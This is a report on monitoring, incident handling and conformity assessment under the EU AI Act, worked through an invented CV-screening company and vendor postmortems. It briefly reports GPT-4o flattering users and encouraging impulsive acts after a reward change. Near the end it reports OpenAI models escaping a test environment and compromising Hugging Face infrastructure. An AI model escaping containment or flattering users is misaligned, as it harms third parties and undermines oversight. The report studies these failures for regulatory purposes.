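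Comparing a model's responses across user settings can reveal the cause of a strange pattern. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found out why its models were mentioning goblins more often. Users had complained that a new model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count them. Mentions had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Some months and several versions later, OpenAI split the responses by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, because its training had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors.

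The habit was mostly harmless, but the same kind of breakdown, by employer, language or software version, could show the CV-screening company where invented reasons come from. Someone still has to suspect the right factor, as the researcher did. OpenAI also found the cause too late to keep the habit out of its next model, GPT-5.5, which was already in training.

### Daily tests, staged releases and supplier notices

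The monitoring plan includes a weekly test on 2,000 CVs. A smaller set of 100, run every morning, can contain traps such as hidden text, an explained career break, or two jobs held at the same time. Language models may answer the same input differently each time, so the company first has to run the set repeatedly to learn how much the results normally vary. Neither test can reveal a fault that is triggered only by kinds of CV it does not contain.

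In a staged release, a few customers get a new version first. The company could choose four employers and randomly assign each of their vacancies to the old or the new version, so that the same version handles all applicants for a job. Differences between the two groups of vacancies then probably come from the software. But if the new version handles 2,500 of the 5,000 applications in a month, a fault that affects one application in 5,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring that month. The comparison also covers only what the company chose to measure.

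A company can use a supplier's notices to decide when to look more closely. Participants in the NIST workshops found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, and notices about faults can be very brief. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, initially listed three affected services and mentioned "a potential issue" without describing any symptom. A company that received it would know only that it should rerun its tests. Suppliers also change servers and settings without changing the model's name, so the company should run the daily test even when no notice has arrived.

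### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of faults that their own checks missed. The products involved, ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose assistants and were not assessed as high-risk under the AI Act, but the companies used most of the methods described above.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

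OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had missed or overruled several warnings. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test before release measured it. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

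It has since promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the figures look good, based on people's impressions if necessary.

For the CV-screening company, employers' satisfaction is the equivalent of the thumbs-up. Recruiters may prefer a version that writes fluent, confident reasons, whether or not they are true. The head of compliance should therefore be able to stop a release because two experienced reviewers distrust it, even if the reviewers cannot yet say why.

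### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models, which caused problems in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers, for 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Correction from 4 September |
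| Wrong server setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in computer code | Reversed on 2 September |
| A code change exposed a bug in other software | Late August | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The three faults also had different symptoms on different equipment, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped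 that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

A daily test would have been an unreliable safeguard in early August. At that time 0.8% of requests were affected, so a test of 100 CVs had a 55% chance of sending at least one to a wrong server, and even that CV's result might have looked normal. Customers had to wait until 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, for Anthropic to announce that it had identified the causes (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

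Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to evaluate quality continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

### A similar case in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes for another decline, this time in its programming tool Claude Code. On 4 March 2026 the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later step, which made the tool forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

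The bug went undetected through reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to be brief had also passed weeks of testing. The company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set, removing the instructions line by line. Anthropic had corrected all three problems by 20 April.

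It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. It now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the instructions broadly, and release risky changes gradually. The 2025 faults arose in a different part of the system, so better tests for them gave little protection against the new ones.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, which had reason to explain failures that the public had already noticed. They do not show how many other faults the same checks caught before release. But in each case people noticed something odd before it showed in the figures, and most of those people were users who could see the outputs. A rejected applicant normally sees neither her score nor the reason for it, so the CV-screening company cannot count on complaints to reveal such a fault and has to pay people to read the system's outputs.

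### When one system's update upsets another

Unplanned behaviour can also arise when systems that each work as intended interact. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), illustrates this with an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different providers.

System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's predictions.

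The provider of A then recalibrates it on newer data, following a plan declared in advance. The update makes A more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose A now rates a 78-year-old man as low-risk after previously rating him as high-risk. System B may suggest a less cautious dose, and C will wait for a larger change in his vital signs before it alerts a nurse. The provider of C chose that setting when the low-risk group contained few patients like him. If C reacts too late, D may also plan his discharge too early.

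Each provider could examine its own system and find nothing wrong. A has become more accurate, and C still gives the same output for the same input. The provider of C might detect the shift in risk ratings if it checks for drift, but only the hospital can see the whole chain. Before accepting the update, the hospital could run last month's patient records through all four systems, once with the old version of A and once with the new, and have clinicians examine every case in which an alert or recommendation changes.

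CERRE asks who should be responsible for such combined effects and points to two provisions of the AI Act. Article 72 requires analysis of interaction with other AI systems, and Article 25(4) requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 25(4) fits the hospital's case poorly, because the hospital connected the systems and the providers of A and C may have no contract with each other.

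The CV-screening company could cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose a new version raises every score by five points, and the company raises the cut-off to match. The shortlists stay the same, so none of the company's alarms goes off. But one employer's scheduling tool invites everyone with a score above 70, so it now invites people the employer never meant to interview. The company can prevent this if it knows which employers have tools that read its scores and warns them before the scale changes.

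## From an alarm to correction and notification

An alarm, a complaint or an odd output should always start the same sequence of steps. The provider confirms the signal, limits the harm, preserves evidence, assesses the severity and cause, notifies the people it is legally required to notify, corrects the system, verifies the correction and updates the risk register. The steps overlap because some legal deadlines may start before anyone knows the cause.

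In the invented example, suppose the supplier changes the underlying language model on Wednesday 1 March 2028, three months after the high-risk rules take effect for recruitment, and does not tell the company. The resulting bias lowers the shortlist rate for an ethnic minority from 20% to 15%, and the system rejects 46 more of the group's qualified members each month than before.

### Confirming the signal

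On Monday 6 March, an employer complains that the system has rejected all four of its applicants from the minority that month. This is weak evidence, because four rejections in a row happen 41% of the time at a shortlist rate of 20% and 52% of the time at 15%. The company logs the complaint and checks that employer's figures, which cover too few applicants to support a conclusion.

On Wednesday 15 March, the comparison across all 40 employers sets off an alarm. The monitoring lead first rules out an error in the data, such as a change to the form on which applicants state their ethnicity. Even then, the alarm could easily be false. Suppose one check in 50 happens when there is a real fault of this size. Out of 1,000 checks, 20 would involve a fault, and the alarm would catch 16 of them. Chance alone would produce such a fall in 2.5% of the other 980 checks, or about 25. Only 16 of about 41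 alarms, or roughly 40%, would be real.

She therefore has reviewers judge 100 new applications from the group, and treats the alarm as confirmed if the system rejects five or more of the 20 or so qualified applicants. This second check would confirm about 13 of the 16 real faults but only one in 50 false alarms, so a confirmed alarm is about 96% likely to be real. The applications must be new because the old ones would repeat any chance fluctuation that set off the alarm. The group sends about 32 applications a day, so the result arrives on Monday 20 March.

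If several alarms are open at once, the company should start with the one that could indicate the worst harm. The bias, which affects one or two qualified people a day, comes before a broken file export that might make 75 CVs a day unreadable to the software, because recruiters already read every CV that the software cannot parse.

### Limiting the harm and keeping the evidence

At a 40% chance of a real fault, the company should take small steps that it can undo. On 16 March it asks the employers to hold their rejection letters and keep vacancies open for a few days, since an employer can still shortlist someone it has not yet turned away. It should not send recruiters only the minority's CVs, because that would reveal who belongs to the group.

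Returning to the earlier language model would stop the harm, if the supplier still offers that model. Otherwise the company may have to switch the tool off or ask recruiters to read every rejected CV. Reviewing them would mean reading about 1,300 CVs a day in total, which would take roughly an hour and 40 minutes for each employer.

Either repair could destroy evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 73* text, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article restricts only investigations, but the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* applies the rule to any change that could impair the assessment, including software updates, new settings, overwritten training data and modified log files. On that reading, switching back to the old model counts as an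 alteration.

The Act also requires immediate correction, so the two duties seem to conflict. A short message to the authorities resolves most of this conflict, because Article 73 requires the provider to inform them but not to wait for permission. Before the repair, the company should save the software version, prompts, settings, cut-offs, scores and test results. It cannot copy a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so its contract should oblige the supplier to keep both versions available. The reviewers then use the faulty version to score the 100 new applications, without passing those scores to employers.

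The monitoring plan requires the company to delete sampled CVs after review, but the company should suspend this rule for the affected CVs. Article 4a also requires it to delete data on ethnicity once it has corrected the bias. The company cannot suspend that requirement, so it should keep the totals and ask early whether the authority needs anything more.

### Corrective action under Article 20

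Under the European Commission's *Article 20* text, the duty to correct applies as soon as a provider considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not comply with the Act, even if there has been no serious incident. The provider must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative in the EU.

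The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from the law on physical products. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall covers systems that deployers already have and includes disabling them. The CV-screening company would withdraw its system by refusing new customers and recall it by switching it off for its 40 existing customers.

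"Reason to consider" is a low threshold, and the alarm of 15 March probably meets it. The company should therefore tell the employers what it suspects when it asks them to hold their letters. A false alarm would worry 40 customers for a few days, but if the alarm is real and the company stays silent, the employers will go on rejecting people unlawfully without knowing it.

Article 20 concerns the system and does not mention the people it has already harmed. By the end of 16 March, the fault has deprived the group of about 26 shortlist places, 24 of which would have gone to qualified people. The company should use the old model to rescore every application received since 1 March and send each employer the names of those who would have been shortlisted; neither step requires knowing an applicant's ethnicity.

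### Systems that present a risk

Article 20 imposes a second duty when the provider becomes aware that its system presents a risk within the meaning of Article 79. The provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the market surveillance authorities and any notified body that certified the system.

The European Commission's *Article 79* text takes its definition of such a risk from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and limits it to health, safety and fundamental rights. That regulation covers products that could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so the provider may have to inform an authority before anyone has been harmed.

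An authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk evaluates the system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. When the problem extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and the provider must correct the system throughout the EU. If the provider does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market. The other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object. If none of them does, the law treats the measure as justified.

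Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority can demand measures against a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but still presents a risk. For instance, the CV-screening company might have followed an approved standard on bias that did not cover schools teaching in a minority language.

### Which findings are serious incidents

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

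The Act required the Commission to explain the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to exist yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described the Commission's guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

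In the draft, the European Commission defines a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the four harms.

A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and a reasonable likelihood of this is enough. A human decision between the malfunction and the harm does not break the link. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only those who passed. The Commission excludes harm from users' wrong and unexpected use, but this exclusion would not cover a recruiter who trusts the scores too much, because that misuse is foreseeable.

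The Commission would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only when they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". It argues that the duty concerns serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The Act contains no such condition. It uses "serious" for the other three kinds of harm but not for this one, so, read literally, it makes a single case of unlawful discrimination reportable. The Commission's interpretation is sensible, but a court might reject it.

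The table applies the draft to findings in the invented example.

| Finding | Serious incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system rejects 8% of qualified applicants, as documented | No | Ordinary errors breach no fundamental right |
| A broken file export raises the rate to 11% | Probably not | This is a malfunction, but without a listed harm; Article 20 still applies |
| The system rejects 46 more qualified members of a minority each month | Probably | It matches the Commission's example of exclusion by ethnicity |
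| One woman loses an interview because of maternity leave | Disputed | The Act's wording covers her case, but the harm is not on a large scale |
| A test finds the bias in an update that no employer has used | No | Nobody has suffered harm |

If there is disagreement about whether a report is required, the company should report. Filling in the form takes a few hours, while wrongly deciding not to report could put the company in breach of Article 73.

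### Deadlines and recipients

| Type of serious incident | Latest report after awareness |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under the general rule, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that finds the cause on the third day must not wait until the fifteenth. For a death, a suspected link is enough to require an immediate report.

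A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The European Commission recommends this when, for example, nobody can tell within two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible. Article 73 sets no date for the complete report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models are more precise, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

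Reports go to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know the location, the Commission would use the deployer's place of business. The CV-screening company may therefore have to send five reports. If one company had developed both the language model and the screening system, it would report to the Commission's AI Office instead, under a rule that the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026.

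Employers that deploy the system must also tell the provider of a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's duties, including reporting the incident. The provider therefore needs someone on call at weekends. The Commission also expects providers to answer the authorities within 24 hours during an investigation.

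After receiving a report, an authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, and if the report concerns fundamental rights, it also informs the national bodies that protect them.

### Narrower duties for medical devices and some other systems

Medical device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious harm to health. Article 73 therefore limits their AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental rights. Each country chooses the authority that receives these reports. If a skin-cancer detector misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under device law, and may also have to report under the AI Act if the detector misses tumours more often in patients with darker skin.

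The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission gives banks and operators of energy and water networks as examples. A bank would still have to report a credit model that used postcodes and systematically rejected applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

The draft is inconsistent on critical infrastructure. One passage treats serious and irreversible disruptions as reportable under the AI Act even after a report under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2. Another exempts providers of AI systems used in critical infrastructure from reporting anything except infringements of rights. The Act supports a narrower exemption, only for providers that are subject to an equivalent reporting duty. A software firm that supplies a power grid but has no such duty would still have to report such a disruption within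 two days.

Most other products that contain high-risk AI, such as lifts and toys, may need reports under both the AI Act and their own product law. The Commission's draft also lists machinery, which now has its own law. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to add rules reflecting Article 73 to that law, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether the two-day limit applies

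The company sells its system in five countries, so the bias may be a widespread infringement, which Article 3(61) describes in two ways. In the first, an unlawful act harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where the act originated or the provider is based. In the second, one operator commits the same kind of infringement at the same time in at least three member states. The text does not join the two descriptions with "and" or "or", so it is unclear whether an infringement must meet both.

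The argument for applying the two-day deadline is straightforward. One faulty model scores applicants in all five countries and disadvantages the same group for the same reason. At least four of those countries are outside the provider's home country. The European Commission also interprets "act or omission" broadly, to include anything causally related to the high-risk system.

A lawyer for the company could raise three objections. The first is that 46 lost interviews might look more like individual harms than harm to a collective interest. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. But it defines a collective interest as one that a group of people share, and members of a minority share an interest in applying for work without discrimination.

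The second argument is that employers make the hiring decisions, so 40 operators may have infringed discrimination law instead of one. This is a serious argument against the second form of widespread infringement, but a weaker one against the first, which can involve more than one operator.

The third is a lack of evidence from individual countries. If the group's applicants are evenly spread, each country has only about 100 of them by 15 March. The system would normally shortlist 20 of those 100 and now shortlists 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company cannot prove from these figures that the shortlisting rate fell in any one country. But it knows that every country uses the same model, and the definition covers harm that is only likely.

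The arguments for two days are stronger overall, though a court could decide otherwise. The company should plan for two days, especially because the general rule would also require it to report immediately once it found a likely cause.

### When the company became aware

Both time limits run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware. Neither the Act nor the draft guidance defines awareness. The example has three possible starting dates.

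| Awareness begins with | Two-day limit | Fifteen-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's complaint, 6 March | 8 March | 21 March |
| The alarm, 15 March | 17 March | 30 March |
| Confirmation, 20 March | 22 March | 4 April |

The reference to the deployer favours the complaint, since the employer suspected discrimination on 6 March. But four rejections were hardly evidence, and a suspicion is not yet awareness of an incident. "Where applicable" may also refer only to deployers that have to report because they cannot reach the provider. If the provider's deadline ran from when the employer knew, the provider could miss it before hearing of the problem. The complaint would matter more if the employer had sent proof, such as two CVs that differed only in the applicant's name and received different results.

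The alarm is better evidence, and a company that has asked 40 employers to hold their letters will find it hard to claim that it knew nothing. But on the figures above, an alarm is more likely to be false than real. Confirmation fits the ordinary meaning of "aware" best. It also resembles practice under the GDPR, where data protection authorities allow a short investigation and consider a company aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred.

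In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks legislators to start the notification period only when a company has confirmed an incident. A provider could abuse such a rule by investigating slowly. The CV-screening company can justify 20 March as the start date because it began its check at once and had to wait for new applications. If it had left the alarm unread for a week, an authority could reasonably count from 15 March.

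An incomplete report submitted on 17 March would be on time under every reading except the one in which the two-day limit runs from the complaint.

### The timeline from fault to updated register

The company's response could run as follows. All dates are in 2028.

| Date | Event or action |
|---|---|
| Wed 1 March | The supplier changes the language model |
| Mon 6 March | One employer complains; the company logs the complaint and checks the employer's figures |
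| Wed 15 March | The alarm goes off; the monitoring lead rules out a data error |
| Thu 16 March | The company informs the employers, asks them to hold rejections and saves the evidence; a test with paired names finds no effect |
| Fri 17 March | It sends incomplete reports to five authorities, then returns to the old model |
| Mon 20 March | Reviewers find that the faulty version rejected six of 20 qualified applicants; several of the six attended schools that teach in the minority's language |
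| Tue 21 March | Paired CVs that differ only in the school confirm the cause |
| Wed 22 March | The company sends the authorities the cause and the number of people affected |
| Fri 24 March | The authorities' seven days end |
| Mon 27 March | The company finishes verifying the correction |
| Tue 28 March | It updates the risk register and sends the complete report |

The first report can be short. It names the system and its version, describes the suspected bias, lists the countries and explains what the company still has to find out. It also gives notice of the return to the old model, which satisfies the rule on alterations.

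Verifying the correction takes longer than making it. Passing the paired test shows that the school no longer matters, but the new model may have had other faults that the old one shares. Reviewers therefore judge two more samples of 100 applications from the group, which take about six days to arrive. The company accepts the correction only if the system wrongly rejects fewer than five qualified people in each sample. A system with an uncorrected fault would pass on one sample 21% of the time, but on both only about 4%.

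Besides noting in the register that it has solved the problem, the company then has to update the entry on discrimination with a new cause (unannounced changes to the supplier's model) and a new measure (a daily test that includes paired CVs with different schools). It also renegotiates the notice clause with its supplier. The head of compliance has to decide whether the repair is a substantial modification, which could require a new conformity assessment.

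### Criticism of the reporting rules

Companies complain most about vagueness. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized terms in the definition that the Act leaves undefined or describes only loosely. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how authorities could assess the threshold for a serious incident uniformly. The Commission adds another undefined term, "large scale". Five authorities could receive the same report from the CV-screening company and disagree about whether the company had to submit it.

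A fixed threshold would be clearer but could easily exclude small minorities. If it were 100 victims a month, the company would never have to report the bias in the example, although it affects 46 of the group's 200 qualified applicants. Adding worked examples to the draft would help more than a fixed threshold. The draft has some, but several of its lists are unfinished.

Near misses are a more serious gap. If the company discovers the bias in an update the day before release, Article 73 does not require a report, and other providers that use the same language model may not learn about it. Medical device law also covers events that might have led to serious harm. Article 20 partly fills the gap, because a system already on the market can present a risk before it injures anyone, but it does not help with a fault that the provider catches before release.

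Whether an incident must be reported can depend on whether it caused damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's reporting duty as a developer of general-purpose models is separate from that of providers of high-risk systems, but those providers face the same problem with near misses.

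Overlapping reporting duties add work during an incident. Suppose an attacker breaks into the screening software, copies CVs and changes scores by ethnicity. The employers may have to report the stolen data under the GDPR within 72 hours, and the provider must report the discrimination under the AI Act. The provider may also have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. It has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

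The Commission has proposed a single entry point for reports under several of these laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws covered, but not the AI Act. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* also notes that the proposal does not yet include AI incidents. DIGITALEUROPE wants to add them, with one template and a common 72-hour deadline for substantive reports.

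Governments may settle for less than the entry point. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands have a joint position on it, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). A counter-proposal published by the Council would leave the reporting laws unchanged and only create a website explaining where, when and how to report. Until legislators agree, a provider can prepare one internal incident file with the facts every form requires. Sending the same facts to several authorities is tedious, but an equality body and a cybersecurity agency need different details.

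The hardest criticism to answer is that the duty to notify gives companies an incentive not to look for bias. A company that never compares ethnic groups receives no alarm, never becomes aware of the bias and has no deadline to meet, while a competitor that checks and finds bias has to write to five authorities and 40 customers. Ignorance is not a legal excuse, however, because Article 72 requires active monitoring and Article 20 applies even when a provider only has reason to consider its system non-compliant. Employers can also reveal a fault, because they must inform the authorities of serious incidents themselves.

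These duties deter a negligent provider only if authorities look for missing reports as well as reading the ones they receive. An inspector could ask for the dates and results of every comparison between groups in the past year. A provider that has reported nothing may simply have a good system, but if it also has no results to show, it has not been monitoring that system.

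## How the programme relates to conformity assessment

The CV-screening company has removed the bias, but its head of compliance still has to decide whether the fix counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the company must repeat the conformity assessment it completed before its first sale. The decision depends largely on what that assessment covered.

### The three procedures of Article 43

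Article 43 assigns every high-risk AI system to one of three procedures. The table follows the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) | Product procedure (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical systems | Recruitment, credit scoring, school exams | Some biometric systems | AI in medical devices |
| Assessor | The provider | A notified body | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
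| Quality management system | The provider checks it against Article 17 | The notified body approves it | The assessor examines it along with the product |
| Monitoring plan | The provider checks that its monitoring matches the documentation | The notified body examines it as part of the documentation | The assessor examines it as part of the documentation |
| Later checks | None on a fixed schedule; authorities may inspect | Periodic audits | Periodic audits by any notified body involved, and checks under the product law |
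| Validity | No certificate, so no expiry date | Up to four years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable |

The CV-screening company uses internal control, as do providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. It must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and use the technical documentation to check that the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also verify that its design process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation, which includes the monitoring plan and a description of the risk management system.

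At that point no monitoring has taken place, so the company can only check whether it is ready to carry out the plan. For example, it could confirm that its standard contract lets it sample employers' rejected CVs and that it has enough reviewers to read 2,500 a month. It then signs a declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, and no outsider has to read the file before the first sale.

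The obvious weakness of internal control is that a company assesses its own work, even when it is in a hurry to launch. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require a notified body for the other seven areas too. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra assessments.

Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management, not the AI system. Unless other standards or common specifications are in place by December 2027, biometric providers will have to use a notified body.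 If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

A notified body can examine the training and test data, demand further tests and carry out its own. If all other means of checking conformity prove insufficient, it can also inspect the trained model. After approval, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The Act does not fix the intervals between audits. The provider must tell the notified body in advance about any change to the approved quality management system. A biometric provider that wanted to halve its monitoring sample would therefore probably have to ask the notified body first, whereas the CV-screening company would only have to record its decision and reasons.

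If a system stops meeting the requirements before its certificate expires, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

The provider of AI in a regulated product follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. This applies even if the product also falls under Annex III. The Digital Omnibus added the periodic audits of Annex VII and an assessment of the Article 17 quality management system. These additions give the assessor considerably more to examine, although the European Parliament and Council call them a technical correction. For example, an auditor who used to ask how a device maker tracks injuries may now also ask how it looks for discrimination.

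Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### How many notified bodies there are

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The Commission lists them in NANDO, its public database of notified bodies, but the available reports suggest there are few. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that, a week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming national authorities, including those that designate notified bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported the same delay for bodies that assess medical devices. When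 the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, they still gave such delays among their reasons. The Commission plans guidelines on the competences and designation of notified bodies, according to a list on IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments.

The legislators have made two arrangements to ease the shortage. Under certain conditions, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, so a body whose application is delayed could lose this power just as its customers need it. For systems that the AI Office supervises and that need a third-party assessment, the Commission will be responsible for the assessment.

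The shortage does not directly affect the CV-screening company, which needs no notified body. But it makes the Commission unlikely to require one for recruitment systems soon.

### Why neither replaces the other

A conformity assessment provides the baseline for the continuous risk assessment programme. Ferrario describes the assessment as fixing this baseline, which consists of the system's intended purpose and the requirements for its proper functioning. Post-market monitoring then tracks whether the system still meets those requirements. If the system is substantially modified, the law treats it as a new system.

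The invented company's baseline includes a wrong-rejection rate of 8% in testing, a limit of 10% and similar results for different groups of applicants. Without these figures, the monitoring lead could not tell whether an estimate of 9.4% meant the system had become worse. The programme in turn provides the evidence that the declaration is still true of the system employers now use. Buscemi and colleagues likewise conclude that both internal control and assessment by a notified body need evidence from design to post-market monitoring.

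A conformity assessment cannot replace the programme, because it cannot detect later changes. If nobody had checked for bias after the supplier changed its language model in March 2028, the system would have continued to reject 46 more qualified members of the minority each month. Over four years, the longest a certificate for an Annex III system can last, that would be 2,208 people.

The programme also cannot replace the assessment, because monitoring finds most faults only after they have harmed someone. Suppose the company released an untested version that wrongly rejected 20% of qualified applicants. The first monthly re-review would probably detect this, but by then 2,000 qualified people would have missed the shortlist, 1,200 more than with the tested version. Monitoring also provides little evidence about some requirements, such as complete technical documentation.

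### The proposal to give conformity an error rate and an expiry date

According to *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), the AI Act treats conformity as a fixed property. A provider establishes conformity before the sale, affixes a CE marking and re-establishes conformity only after a substantial modification. The Act does not specify how confident the provider must be in its claim of conformity, how long the claim holds or what share of certified systems may turn out to be unacceptable.

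This criticism is right about confidence. Article 9 requires "probabilistic thresholds", but a provider can meet a 10% limit whether it tests 50 people or 5,000. The criticism is only partly right about expiry. Certificates from notified bodies expire, but most Annex III systems will rely on declarations based on internal control, which do not.

Under deVadoss's proposal, a provider would claim a maximum failure rate for one exact configuration and a declared mix of cases. The claim would have a stated confidence level and end date, and the provider would name a fallback for when it lapses. The CV-screening company might claim with 95% confidence that, until 30 June 2028, the current version wrongly rejects no more than 10% of qualified applicants from its five countries. If the claim lapsed, recruiters would sort the applications themselves.

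To support this claim with a random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants, the system could wrongly reject at most 84 of them. A system with a true wrong-rejection rate of 10% would stay within that limit less than 5% of the time. The company's system, with a true rate of 8%, would pass only about 70% of the time. With 2,000 applicants it would pass about 92% of the time, so a provider that wants a reliable result has a reason to collect more evidence.

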